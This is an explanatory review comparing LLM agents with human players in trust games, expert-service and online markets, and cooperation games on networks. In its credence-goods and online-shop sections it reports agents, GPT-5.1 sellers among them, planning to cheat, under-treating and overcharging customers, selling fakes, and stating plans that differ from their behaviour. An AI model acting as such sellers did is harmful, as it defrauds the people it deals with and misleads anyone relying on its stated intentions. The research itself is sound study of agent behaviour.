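The study's control, a dictator game, makes GPT-4's resemblance to people look weaker. The receiver in this game cannot return anything, so the sender cannot expect repayment. People gave $3.60 and GPT-4 gave $6.30. The prospect of repayment therefore accounts for $2.40 of the $6.00 that people gave in the trust game, but only $0.60 of GPT-4's $6.90. GPT-4 seems to have been mostly generous rather than trusting.

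In another test, players could take a fixed sum or a 46% chance of a better result. Among people, 29% took the chance when it was a plain gamble, and 54% did when the result depended on another person's choice. GPT-4's rates were 21% and 72%, a difference in the same direction but about twice as large. In repeated games, at least 14 of 16 pairs of GPT-4 agents met each of three criteria for human-like play, such as returning more than the sender gave. These criteria were loose, since two programs that always sent $5 and returned $7 would have met all of them.

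### Later models

Later studies found much larger differences between models. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard gave about as much as people in a single game but returned 23% to 32%, compared with 17% for people. In repeated games, ChatGPT-4 returned 51%, people 34%, and Claude and Bard between 17% and 21%. The human figure of 17% is less than half the 37% in the meta-analysis, though the two may not measure quite the same thing. Whether a model that returned 27% would seem more or less generous than people therefore depends on which figure is used.

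A model's behaviour also depends on the goal in its prompt. In *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025) had models play ten rounds as the sender against a program that always returned the same share. The table shows each model's earnings as a percentage of what it could have earned if it had known the program's behaviour.

| Sender and its goal | Program returns nothing | Returns half | Returns everything |
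|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, maximise profit | 93% | 90% | 75% |
| o3-mini, maximise profit | 100% | 67% | 40% |
| o3-mini, be helpful | 92% | 98% | 96% |
| o3-mini, seek risk | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The o3-mini model gave almost nothing when told to maximise profit, and everything when told to seek risk. A sender who keeps $10 in every round earns $100, or 67% of the possible $150 when the program it plays with returns half. An agent that sends nothing never finds out that its partner is trustworthy. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned that it could test its partner by sending a small amount first. The o1-mini model, which behaved much like o3-mini, wrote that it was playing a "one-shot game", although the researchers told it how many rounds remained. As a delegate, it would have cost its principal up to two thirds of the possible earnings.

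Yan and colleagues tested how much 20 models expect receivers to return. They showed each model five past exchanges, asked it to predict the share that the next receiver would return, and used its answer to generate five new exchanges. After about 20 repetitions, the starting examples no longer mattered and the answers reflected the model's own assumptions. GPT-4.1's assumptions were closest to the human data, while GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast expected receivers to return less than people do. A model's rating on a chatbot leaderboard did not predict how closely its assumptions matched the human data.

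In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 how a character's age, education or personality would affect the amount it gave in a trust game, and then had the same models play those characters. The models' predictions often failed to match how the characters played. When the larger Llama model ranked age groups by how trusting they would be, without being told about the game, the order was the exact reverse of the one its characters then produced. A researcher therefore cannot check a simulated population just by asking the model how its characters will behave.

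Models' answers to trust questionnaires can also be a poor guide to their behavior. Most of the 19 models in *Propensity to trust in Large Language Models* (Plebe, 2026) described themselves as very trusting, but their answers did not predict how readily they handed tasks to others. In *Social Priors* (2026), a model trained on unflattering descriptions of AI users scored lower than the original model on a trust questionnaire but sent more money to unfamiliar partners.

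### A market for expert services

The trust game has only one way to cheat, but a car mechanic has several, because the customer cannot tell what the car needs. Economists call services like car repair credence goods. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011), an experiment with 936 people, separates three kinds of fraud. Under-treatment means doing too little, so the customer pays and the car still doesn't work. Over-treatment means replacing more parts than necessary. Overcharging means doing the right repair but billing for work the mechanic never did.

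Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, ran the same market with GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025. Four agents were sellers and four were customers. Each customer had a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and only the sellers knew which. A full treatment cost the seller 6 and solved either problem, while a cheap treatment cost 2 and solved only small problems. Each seller posted one price for each treatment, in whole numbers from 1 to 11. Customers saw the prices and either chose a seller or stayed out and received 1.6. Those who chose a seller had to accept that seller's treatment and bill.

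A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer. If no rule stops the seller, the most profitable plan is to give everyone the cheap treatment and charge the higher price, *p*. A customer who expects this gains on average

½ × (10 − *p*) + ½ × (0 − *p*) = 5 − *p*.

The customer's payoff is 2 at a price of 3, which is better than staying out of the market, but only 1 at a price of 4, which is worse. Competition should therefore bring the price down to 3, where the seller still makes a profit of 1.

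Two rules can improve on this. If treatment is verifiable, sellers must charge for the treatment they gave, which prevents overcharging. If sellers are liable, they must solve the problem, which prevents under-treatment.

| Rule | Fraud still possible | Predicted price | Customer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All three kinds | 3 for any treatment | 2 |
| Verifiable treatment | Under- and over-treatment | 3 for cheap, 7 for full | 5 |
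| Liability | Over-treatment and overcharging | 5 for any treatment | 5 |

When treatment is verifiable, the seller's incentive to cheat depends on the margin on each treatment (price minus cost) more than on the prices themselves. If the treatments cost 2 and 6, a seller charging 3 and 7 earns 1 either way and has no reason to cheat. At prices of 4 and 7, the seller earns 2 on the cheap treatment and 1 on the full one, so a selfish seller will always give the cheap one. A customer who understands this can judge from the price list whether a seller is likely to be honest.

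Erlei and Meub also varied the sellers' goals. Some prompts stated no goal, and others told the seller to care only about its own profit, only about fairness between itself and the customer, or only about their joint profit.

### Meeting once

In the first set of simulations, agents met only once, in 50 markets for each combination of rule and goal. Without rules, the market usually collapsed. Own-profit sellers charged about 5 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the full one, and sellers without a stated goal charged 5 and 8. Both kinds planned to cheat every customer. Customers would have lost 2 or 3 on average, so they were right to stay away. But they also avoided the fairness sellers, who charged 4 and 8 and planned to treat them mostly honestly, even though they would have gained about 4 by buying. Only joint-profit sellers, who charged about 2 and 6, attracted nearly everyone.

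Verifiable treatment should have let customers tell good offers from bad ones. Sellers without a stated goal charged 4 and 7, which gave them a reason to cheat, yet every customer accepted. Sellers whose stated goal was their own profit charged 5 and 9, with equal margins, and every customer refused. According to the theory, both choices were mistakes, but refusing was sensible because the own-profit sellers mostly planned to cheat, even though honesty would have earned them just as much.

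Liability worked for every goal. All the customers entered the market, because they knew the seller had to solve their problem. Selfish sellers still overcharged them, but this only moved money from customers to sellers. Dulleck and colleagues also found liability crucial for people.

### Sixteen rounds, compared with people

In the second set, the same eight agents met for 16 rounds and remembered their own past results. Erlei and Meub ran 15 markets for each combination. They left out liability because it had already solved the problem. The table compares agents in the markets without rules, where customers could not recognise sellers from one round to the next, with the people in Dulleck and colleagues' experiment.

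| | People | GPT-5.1, no stated goal | Own profit | Fairness | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who enter | 73% | 77% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Under-treatment of big problems | 73% | 100% | 100% | 2% | 6% |
| Overcharging | 79% | 62% | 99% | 4% | 7% |
| Average price paid | 5.35 | 4.66 | 3.95 | 4.37 | 3.43 |
| Seller's profit per round | 2.36 | 2.04 | 1.31 | −0.01 | −0.82 |
| Customers per active seller | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.5 |

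Prices fell over the first few rounds, and most customers then entered the market. Without a social goal, GPT-5.1 agents participated at rates close to people's, but their sellers behaved far more uniformly than human sellers. Human sellers under-treated about three quarters of big problems, while the agents under-treated almost all or almost none, depending on one sentence in the prompt. The agents did not produce a mixture of honest and dishonest sellers, so using them as stand-ins for people would miss the variation in the human market.

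Trade was also much more concentrated than with human customers. Most customers usually bought from one seller, probably because four copies of one model that see the same prices tend to choose the same seller.

The two altruistic goals nearly eliminated under-treatment, but at the sellers' expense. Joint-profit sellers lost money in a typical round. Fairness sellers broke even at best in this market, though they made a profit of 0.85 per round when treatment was verifiable. A business would not want to delegate to either kind of seller unless treatment was verifiable.

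### Why low prices are not enough

Making treatment verifiable changed the agents' behaviour less than it changed people's. The rate of under-treatment fell from 73% to 53% among people but stayed at 100% among agents without a stated goal. The average price these agents charged fell to 2.70, about half of what people paid, and 99% of customers entered the market.

Erlei and Meub attribute this to customers looking at prices and ignoring sellers' margins. Suppose one seller charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the full one, and another charges 3 and 5. The second looks cheaper, but it would lose 1 on every full treatment, so it has a strong reason to give only the cheap one. Its customers would then gain 2 on average, compared with 5 from an honest seller charging 3 and 7. The actual prices resembled the second seller's. Sellers without a stated goal who attracted customers charged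 about 2.7 and 5.5, so they earned 0.7 on each cheap treatment and would have lost 0.5 on each full one.

Customers lost more by ignoring sellers' margins in markets without rules. There, they paid sellers with no stated goal an average of 4.66 for a treatment that solved only small problems and was therefore worth 5 on average. They could expect to gain about 0.34 from a visit, compared with 1.6 from staying out. A seller with moderately low prices can therefore keep cheating such customers indefinitely.

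This finding is relevant to anyone who wants an agent to shop for them. The customers did not use what they knew about the seller's costs to predict what the seller would do, even though the costs were in their instructions and they had answered comprehension questions correctly before the game.

### Reputation

In some of the 16-round markets, customers could recognise sellers. Each customer knew only how a seller had treated it, not how the seller had treated others. The table shows the rate of under-treatment in each kind of market.

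| | People | No stated goal | Own profit | Fairness | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules, anonymous sellers | 73% | 100% | 100% | 2% | 6% |
| No rules, recognisable sellers | 64% | 87% | 100% | 5% | 3% |
| Verifiable, anonymous sellers | 53% | 100% | 97% | 0% | 3% |
| Verifiable, recognisable sellers | 36% | 99% | 100% | 2% | 13% |

Human sellers cheated less under both rules when customers could recognise them. Among the agents, only the sellers with no stated goal improved much, and only without rules. This difference between humans and agents is partly one of degree, since Dulleck and colleagues concluded that reputation had little influence on how well the human market worked. Total income in the human market without rules barely changed, from 14.3 to 14.4 per round.

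Reputation can work only if customers act on it. An unsolved problem proves that the seller under-treated the customer, because the full treatment always works. The customer agents had this evidence in their history but kept returning to low-priced sellers. Punishing a cheat would also have achieved little when all four sellers ran on the same model with the same goal, because the customer had no honest seller to switch to. Overcharging is harder to punish, because a customer who gets a high bill after the problem is solved cannot tell whether the problem was big.

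Erlei and Meub report that reputation also had large and opposite effects on income. With own-profit sellers, it cut customers' total earnings over 16 rounds from $160 to $55, while with sellers that had no stated goal, it raised them from $103 to $184. These effects are doubtful. If every seller gives the cheap treatment, a visit creates ½ × 10 − 2 = 3 on average, shared between customer and seller, so four visits create at most 12 per round on average, whatever the prices. Own-profit sellers under-treated every big problem in both conditions, yet the reported totals are 15.2 without reputation and 9.8 with it. Most likely, big problems were much rarer by chance in one condition than in the other, in which case the fall in income is weak evidence about reputation's effect.

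### How far the comparison holds

The paper's finding that agent markets are generally more efficient than human ones also needs care. Efficiency here is

(total income − income if nobody trades) / (24 − income if nobody trades),

where 24 is the total when every seller treats every customer honestly. By this measure, the market without rules or reputation was 13% efficient with people and 47% efficient with agents that had no stated goal. But total income was almost the same, at 14.3 and 14.6. The difference arises because human sellers without customers received 1.6 each, as customers who stayed out did, while idle LLM sellers received nothing. People therefore started from 12.8 and agents from 6.4. Having nothing to fall back on may also have made the agents cut their prices further.

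The main weakness is that all the results come from one model and one prompt design. The prompt reminded sellers that they had no legal obligation to solve the customer's problem, which may have encouraged them to cheat. It also told all the agents that the other seven players were AI agents, whereas the human participants knew they were playing with people. People might also behave differently in a market that included both humans and AI agents. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found that people facing an AI partner made choices that lowered payoffs in all five games it tested, including the trust game.

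The rate of fraud could change with another model or a different reminder. The finding about prices and margins may be more reliable, since it appeared under both rules and in both single and repeated play, but it also needs to be tested on other models.

### Warrants in an online shop

GPT-4o, an older model, cheated much less in a simpler market. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online shop with ten sellers and ten buyers over ten rounds. A high-quality product cost $4 to make, sold for $8 and was worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality one cost $2, sold for $3 and was worth $4. Sellers could advertise a low-quality product as high-quality and make $6 profit, compared with $4 from an honest high-quality sale. The buyer discovered the fake only after paying, and lost $4.

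In one version, buyers could only rate sellers. In the other, sellers could also attach a warrant by staking $8 on the truth of their claim that a product was high quality. A buyer who found the claim was false could pay $1 to challenge it and collect the stake. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability *p*, the seller's expected profit in dollars from a fake is 6 − 8*p*, which is less than the $4 profit from an honest sale whenever *p* is above one quarter.

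| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Products sold | 357 | 462 |
| Fakes sold | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Fakes fell from about 13% of sales to 3%. The result agrees with an earlier experiment, described by Lei and colleagues, in which LLM sellers dealt with human buyers. But each version had only five runs, and the number of fakes varied widely from run to run.

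The simulation is a weak test of reputation because the buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer, and did. Sellers therefore never lost a sale because of a bad rating, though their prompt included a warning that some products might not sell. A seller interested only in profit would have sold only fakes, without warrants. The agents mostly sold honestly, and warrants did help somewhat, which shows that the agents were not simply calculating their best strategy.

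The sellers' stated plans were also a poor guide to their behavior. When asked beforehand, all the sellers in the ratings-only market said they intended to exploit the last rounds, when a bad reputation no longer matters. Yet the number of low-quality products peaked at 48 in the first round and then settled at 10 to 13 per round, so any rise in fakes at the end must have been small.

Lei and colleagues also put sellers under financial pressure with messages about higher fees, debts or a price war. With warrants, sellers sold on average no fakes when told of higher fees and one when told of debts, but eight when told of a price war, close to the ten they sold without warrants. A stake large enough to deter fraud in normal times may therefore fail when sellers believe that honest profits are disappearing.

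### Choosing the first offer

In both of these markets, customers could see every seller's offer, whereas real customers have to find sellers first. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market built by researchers at Microsoft, customers' agents search for businesses, ask the businesses' agents about products and prices, and pay for an order. The businesses are invented Mexican restaurants and building contractors. One customer, for example, wants a restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking.

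Such conversations could reduce information asymmetry, because a business's agent can answer questions that its website doesn't cover. The best models came close to the ideal result for customers, but only when the search function worked perfectly, and their results got much worse as the market grew. Businesses could also manipulate the agents.

All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this made speed 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as quality. If the first of four equally good offers is 10 times as likely to win as each of the others, it gets 77% of the orders, and if it is 30 times as likely, 91%. GPT-5.1's customer agents did compare prices before choosing. An agent that takes the first offer gives businesses a reason to answer quickly but little reason to lower their prices or improve what they sell.

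## Repeated cooperation on networks, compared with people

Unlike customers, who can leave a seller who cheats them, neighbours and colleagues usually have to keep dealing with each other, and someone who helps may get nothing back. Researchers study this with the networked Prisoner's Dilemma, a repeated social dilemma in which each player deals only with those they are linked to in a network. Thousands of people have played it, so it is a good test of whether LLM agents can stand in for people.

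### One player on a ring

Suppose the players sit in a ring, and each plays with the person on either side. In every round, a player can cooperate by paying 10 points per neighbour, which gives each neighbour 60 points, or defect by doing nothing. A player must make the same choice for both neighbours. Let *k* be the number of neighbours, *m* the number who cooperate, *c* the cost per neighbour and *b* the benefit to each. A player earns *bm* − *ck* by cooperating and *bm* by defecting.

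| Neighbours who cooperate | Points for cooperating | Points for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | 0 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 100 | 120 |

A player always earns 20 points more in a round by defecting than by cooperating. But each player earns 100 points a round if everyone on the ring cooperates, and nothing if everyone defects.

Theorists predict that cooperation can last on a fixed network if

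*b*/*c* > *k*,

that is, if the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds the number of neighbours. The ratio here is 6 and each player has two neighbours, so the condition holds. To see why, imagine a row of cooperators next to a row of defectors. At the border, the last cooperator earns 40 and the first defector earns 60. Further inside the rows, cooperators earn 100 and defectors earn nothing.

Suppose each player at the border copies whichever neighbour earned more. The last cooperator has a cooperating neighbour who earned 100 and a defecting neighbour who earned 60, so it keeps cooperating. The first defector has a cooperating neighbour who earned 40 and a defecting neighbour who earned nothing, so it starts to cooperate, and the row of cooperators grows. If the benefit were 20 instead of 60, both comparisons would be ties, and if it were below 20, defection would spread.

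Real players may not behave like this. The first defector earns 60, more than either neighbour, and would keep defecting if they considered their own score. The rule might still work for people for a simpler reason. When *b* is greater than *ck*, a cooperator gains overall if just one neighbour cooperates, so people who cooperate as long as they don't lose by it will continue.

### Two human experiments that disagree

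Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, tested the rule on rings like this one. In a laboratory, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds in groups of about eight, with two neighbours each and a ratio of 6. Students who kept the same neighbours cooperated at a high and steady rate. When the software moved everyone to a new place on the ring before each round, cooperation declined.

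The researchers then recruited 1,163 people online for games of 15 rounds in groups of about 24, with two, four or six neighbours and ratios of 2, 4 or 6. In the second half of the game, cooperation held steady where the ratio exceeded the number of neighbours and kept falling elsewhere. Where cooperation held steady, cooperators ended up next to each other, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators.

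A larger experiment had already found no such effect. In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) placed 1,229 students from 42 Spanish high schools on two networks: a lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each, and a heterogeneous network of 604 players with between two and 16 neighbours each. A player earned 7 points from a neighbour when both cooperated, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, and nothing from a neighbour who defected. On both networks, cooperation started at about 60%, dropped quickly to 40% and settled near 30%.

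The rule predicts a better result. Let *T* be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for cooperating against a defector. The equivalent of the benefit-to-cost ratio is then

(*T* + *R* − *P* − *S*) / (*T* + *P* − *R* − *S*) = (10 + 7) / (10 − 7) ≈ 5.7,

which is more than four. Rand and colleagues reply that each network ran only once, so the experiment amounts to two independent observations, and that teenagers may have experimented more than older players would.

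Another explanation, from Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, is that people don't copy successful neighbours. The students' choices depended on what their neighbours did, not on what they earned. Students who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again when more of their neighbours had cooperated. Students who had just defected responded much less, and if anything cooperated less when their neighbours cooperated more. The researchers call this "moody" conditional cooperation. In *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, Gracia-Lázaro (2012) had used a model to predict that the shape of the network would not matter if people behaved this way.

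"No network effect" could refer to the type of network or to whether neighbours stayed fixed. Cooperation was nearly the same on the lattice and the heterogeneous network. The effect of shuffling neighbours is less clear. The students cooperated less when the software shuffled their neighbours, but they played that version second, after cooperation had already fallen, so some of the difference may just be the earlier decline carrying over.

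Other experiments are inconclusive. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments...*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analysed the choices of 400 people on fixed and changing lattices. These people cooperated much less than theory predicts, but according to Rand and colleagues, most earlier experiments had used ratios too low to meet the condition. The review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* concludes that networks neither support nor inhibit cooperation in general, and that their effect depends on how individuals revise their choices. If so, a stand-in that revises its choices differently from people could match them on one network but not on a new one.

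### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the ring

The claim that LLM agents adapt poorly to networks goes back to Han, Battu and colleagues' *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (2024). They repeated the ring experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using 8 agents for the long games and 25 for the 15-round games, and ran each version five times. They gave the models the instructions from the human experiment and also told them to pretend to be a human playing a prisoner's dilemma.

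GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time in every condition, whatever the ratio or the number of neighbours. In the long games, its cooperation rate also rose and fell every second round, which never happened with people. GPT-4 cooperated more when its neighbours were shuffled than when they stayed the same, the opposite of the human pattern.

Han and colleagues' conclusion that LLMs do not adjust to the structure of a network fits GPT-3.5 but is too strong for GPT-4. With fixed neighbours, GPT-4 cooperated a lot when it had only two neighbours and the ratio was high, and much less as the number of neighbours grew. They also report that GPT-4 tended to establish cooperation whenever the ratio was at least equal to the number of neighbours, which is close to the rule that people followed. The agents' earnings support the conclusion better. Defectors always earned more than cooperators, even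 where the ratio was high, so the agents probably didn't form the clusters that protected human cooperators.

GPT-4 may have cooperated more when its neighbours were shuffled simply because it had no memory of earlier rounds. The paper describes the shuffled game as one in which players have no memory of past encounters. If the agents really had none, every round was like a first round, when GPT-4 usually cooperates.

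In another test, the researchers surrounded one agent with four cooperators and gradually replaced three of them with defectors. GPT-4 and Claude cooperated at a high rate at first, but their rates fell to near zero. Mixtral and GPT-3.5 started near 50% and ended somewhat lower. The paper's discussion gives a different list of the models that responded, but it also includes GPT-4. An agent can therefore respond to its neighbours' behaviour without treating a fixed network differently from a shuffled one.

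### Llama 4 in place of the Spanish students

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) has a stronger basis for comparison because the researchers had the data from the Spanish experiment. They rebuilt both networks with an agent in each student's place, and used the same payoffs, number of rounds and sequence of shuffled neighbours. As in the original, the prompt called the two choices "green" and "brown" and never named the game. After each round, agents learned what their neighbours had chosen and earned.

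The researchers first tried nine open-weight models on the lattice, and the models settled at very different levels of cooperation. Even removing a model's trained tendency to refuse requests altered how its cooperation changed over time. A version of Meta's Llama 4, a 2025 model, came closest to the students, so the researchers used it for the main experiments. Its good fit to the students' average on the lattice is therefore partly a result of selection, since one of nine models that behave so differently is likely to come close.

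The table shows average cooperation and the spread between individuals (the standard deviation of how often each one cooperated).

| Network | People: average | People: spread | Llama 4: average | Llama 4: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 0.368 | 0.170 | 0.291 | 0.069 |
| Lattice, shuffled neighbours | 0.292 | 0.209 | 0.238 | 0.047 |
| Heterogeneous, fixed neighbours | 0.405 | 0.158 | 0.314 | 0.148 |
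| Heterogeneous, shuffled neighbours | 0.322 | 0.209 | 0.361 | 0.089 |

Like the students, the Llama 4 agents became less cooperative in the early rounds and then levelled off. On the fixed lattice, the correlation between the two groups' cooperation rates over time was 0.61, but the correlation between their round-to-round changes was only 0.28. Overall, the agents cooperated about 8 percentage points less than the students.

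### The same path from different individuals

The lattice agents were far more alike than the students. Some of the spread in any population is chance. If every player cooperated with the same probability *p* in each of *n* rounds, like a biased coin, the spread would be

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For Llama 4's average over 51 rounds, the formula gives a spread of 0.064, and the actual spread was 0.069. The 625 agents therefore differed from each other only slightly more than they would if each had cooperated at random with the same probability in every round. For the students, the formula gives 0.068, but the actual spread was 0.170. A few students cooperated more than 70% of the time, and a sizeable group less than 20%.

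The narrow spread is not surprising, since the agents were copies of one model with nearly the same prompt. Telling them they were students, or men or women, made little difference, and neither did varying how much randomness the model used. Qwen3-32B, the second-best match, also produced too narrow a spread.

On the fixed heterogeneous network, the agents' spread of 0.148 was close to the human spread of 0.158. The agents there had different numbers of neighbours and different local histories, so the spread may come from their positions in the network rather than from anything like differences in character. Among the students, the number of neighbours had no clear effect on cooperation.

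The agents also followed different decision rules from people. For each player, the researchers estimated the probability of cooperating given the player's own last choice and the share of neighbours who had cooperated. Llama 4's probability of cooperating often changed more steeply with its neighbours' choices than people's did. On the fixed lattice, its probabilities typically differed from people's by about 40 percentage points after it had cooperated and 24 after it had defected. The estimates for Llama 4 barely changed across 20 repeated runs, so the mismatch isn't due to chance.

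Because some students may have played at random, the researchers also replaced a fifth of the agents with programs that chose at random. On the fixed lattice, this reduced the errors in the decision rule to about 26 and 18 points. Players also repeated their last choice 63% of the time, up from 58% with Llama 4 alone and close to the students' 64%.

The same test shows that matching the average is weak evidence that a simulation behaves like people. The typical error in the average path was 0.098 with Llama 4 alone and fell to 0.049 when 60% of the players chose at random. Random players cooperate half the time, so adding them raises an average that was too low. A researcher who looked only at the average would prefer the simulation with random players, even though it is implausible that most of the students chose at random.

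Llama 4 doesn't accurately reproduce how people respond to a cooperative neighbour, even where its average level of cooperation is about right. This error matters most when predicting the effect of a change. For example, whether a school would benefit from putting one committed cooperator in each group depends on how the others respond to that person.

### Fixed or shuffled neighbours

The results of the two studies of LLM agents seem to conflict on whether agents cooperate more with fixed neighbours. GPT-4 cooperated less with them. Llama 4 cooperated more with them on the lattice (29% compared with 24%) but less on the heterogeneous network (31% compared with 36%). The students cooperated more with fixed neighbours on both networks. The heterogeneous network is the fairer test, because the researchers had chosen Llama 4 for its fit on the lattice.

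The payoffs and prompts differed as well as the models, so the lattice result should not be credited simply to a newer model. On the ring, a cooperator loses points to a defecting neighbour, but in the Spanish game it earns nothing from one. GPT-4 received a running dialogue, while Llama 4 saw only the previous round. Llama 4's prompt also stated that its neighbours "are humans", and Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues report that this wording substantially affected its behaviour.

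An agent that ignored the shape of its network would match the Spanish students, who behaved alike on both networks, but not the people on the American rings. Failing to adapt to a network therefore makes an agent a worse stand-in only if people adapt to that network. Running one recent model on both designs, several times each, would be more informative than comparing these two studies.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with people who had played 100 rounds of the two-player game, either with one partner or with a different partner each time. People cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 29% with changing ones. Qwen 2.5 7B always cooperated with both, and Gemma 7B cooperated 93% of the time with a fixed partner and 88% with changing ones. Phi Mini cooperated more with changing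 partners (50%) than with a fixed one (28%).

The study is small, with apparently one game per model and condition, and the models had to answer with a single letter. In the game with changing partners, the partner was also a memoryless copy of the model, unlike the partners the human players faced. Still, none of the five models came close to the drop of 27 percentage points, which is a large effect for a stand-in to miss.

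### Networks that change

People seem to cooperate more reliably when they can choose whom they deal with than when their network is fixed. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, found that people kept cooperating at a high rate when they could change their links often, but that cooperation failed when they could rarely do so. People cut links to defectors and made new ones with cooperators, so defectors lost partners.

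In a later experiment, *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, groups of people started at about 70% cooperation. After 15 rounds, cooperation had fallen to 43% on fixed networks, but only to 57% when players received random suggestions about which links to change.

In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2025) gave LLM agents the same opportunity. Eight agents started with a dollar each and played 16 rounds. To cooperate, an agent paid 5 cents per neighbour, and each neighbour gained 10 cents. After each round, agents could cut a link or add one, knowing what the other agent had just done. The table shows how often agents cooperated when all eight ran on the same model.

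| Model | Clusters with shortcuts | A few agents with many links | Random links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 | 19% | 47% | 76% |
| Phi-3 | 32% | 40% | 43% |

The paper attributes the higher cooperation rates on the random network to its random structure. A simpler explanation is that cooperating cost less there. The paper gives figures for the games that mixed models. In those games, agents on the random network started with an average of 2.5 neighbours, so cooperating cost about 13 cents a round. Agents on the clustered network started with an average of 6.25 neighbours out of a possible seven, so cooperating cost about 31 cents a round. An agent that kept cooperating on the clustered network and got nothing back would have run out of money after three rounds, and the rules would then have forced it to defect.

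The study also had no version with fixed links, so it can't show that changing links helped. Mistral probably cooperated by default rather than because it could punish defectors. It cooperated in every round even though the benefit-to-cost ratio was only 2, below the average number of neighbours on every network.

The wording of the prompt had a large effect. Agents cooperated 65% of the time with a neutral prompt, 93% when instructed to maximise society's wealth and, oddly, 89% when instructed to maximise their own. Perhaps mentioning wealth made the gains from mutual cooperation more prominent. The models were small and the study had no human players, so it is weak evidence of how current agents or people would use the freedom to choose partners.

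### Sharing a resource

In another kind of social dilemma, everyone draws on a common stock. Suppose a lake can hold at most 100 tonnes of fish and starts full, and whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to that limit. Five fishers can each take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely, but if each takes 20, the lake is empty after the first month.

GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues, had LLM agents share a resource for 12 rounds. Most models used up the resource, often in the first round, and none sustained it in more than 54% of runs. Stronger models did better, and all models did better when they had to reason about fewer quantities. The researchers found this hopeful because it suggested that the agents failed through poor reasoning and would improve.

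GovSim is now mainly of historical interest, since its models are at least two years old. Its optimistic conclusion also depends on the fact that an agent that empties the lake has nothing to catch next month. An agent that thinks ahead therefore has a self-interested reason to limit its catch, provided the others do too.

A 2025 experiment by Guzman and colleagues used a game in which thinking ahead can discourage cooperation. Agents could pay into a common pool that benefited everyone equally, whether or not they had paid, so each did better by letting the others pay. They could also join a group whose members could punish free-riders. Ordinary models overwhelmingly joined, and free-riding fell. Most reasoning models, which write out long calculations before they answer, stayed out and contributed less.

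The reasoning models also ended up earning less themselves, so they didn't outwit anyone. A sound calculation would have led them to join. Similarly, when helping was free, o3 agents bargained over information although they gained nothing by it.

Agents can also use reasoning to pursue whatever goal the prompt sets. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), Gemini Pro agents bid for a resource, and each received a share proportional to its bid. If the whole resource is worth 2 to each of two agents, selfish bidding leads both to bid 0.5, and each earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but earns 0.9.

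When agents were told to consider only the current round, they bid selfishly. They settled on low bids when they played for ten rounds and were told in the prompt why low bids were advantageous and advised to match cooperation and punish exploitation. One agent reasoned that holding its bid at 0.1 would invite the other to match it. Because the strategy was in the prompt, this is evidence that the agents could carry out a cooperative plan, but not that they could devise one.

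### Knowing the odds and ignoring them

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a game where cooperation is sometimes wasteful. Six players start with 40 units each and can pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps the units they have left. If it doesn't, a disaster destroys everyone's savings with probability *p*.

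A player who pays an equal share of the target gives 20 and keeps 20. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − *p*, which is worth 40(1 − *p*) on average. The group therefore does better to pay only if

20 > 40(1 − *p*),

that is, if *p* is above one half. At a risk of 10%, a group that pays nothing expects 36 units each, so a group that meets the target gives up 16 of them for very little protection.

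In groups of identical agents, four of the five models paid about an equal share at every positive level of risk, and four paid even when the risk was zero and the money was lost. The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The original prompt called the pool a "climate account" and said that the group "must" reach the target, but plainer wording made no difference. Telling agents that only their own final payoff mattered reduced most models' payments at zero risk. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little when the risk was low and an equal share when it was high.

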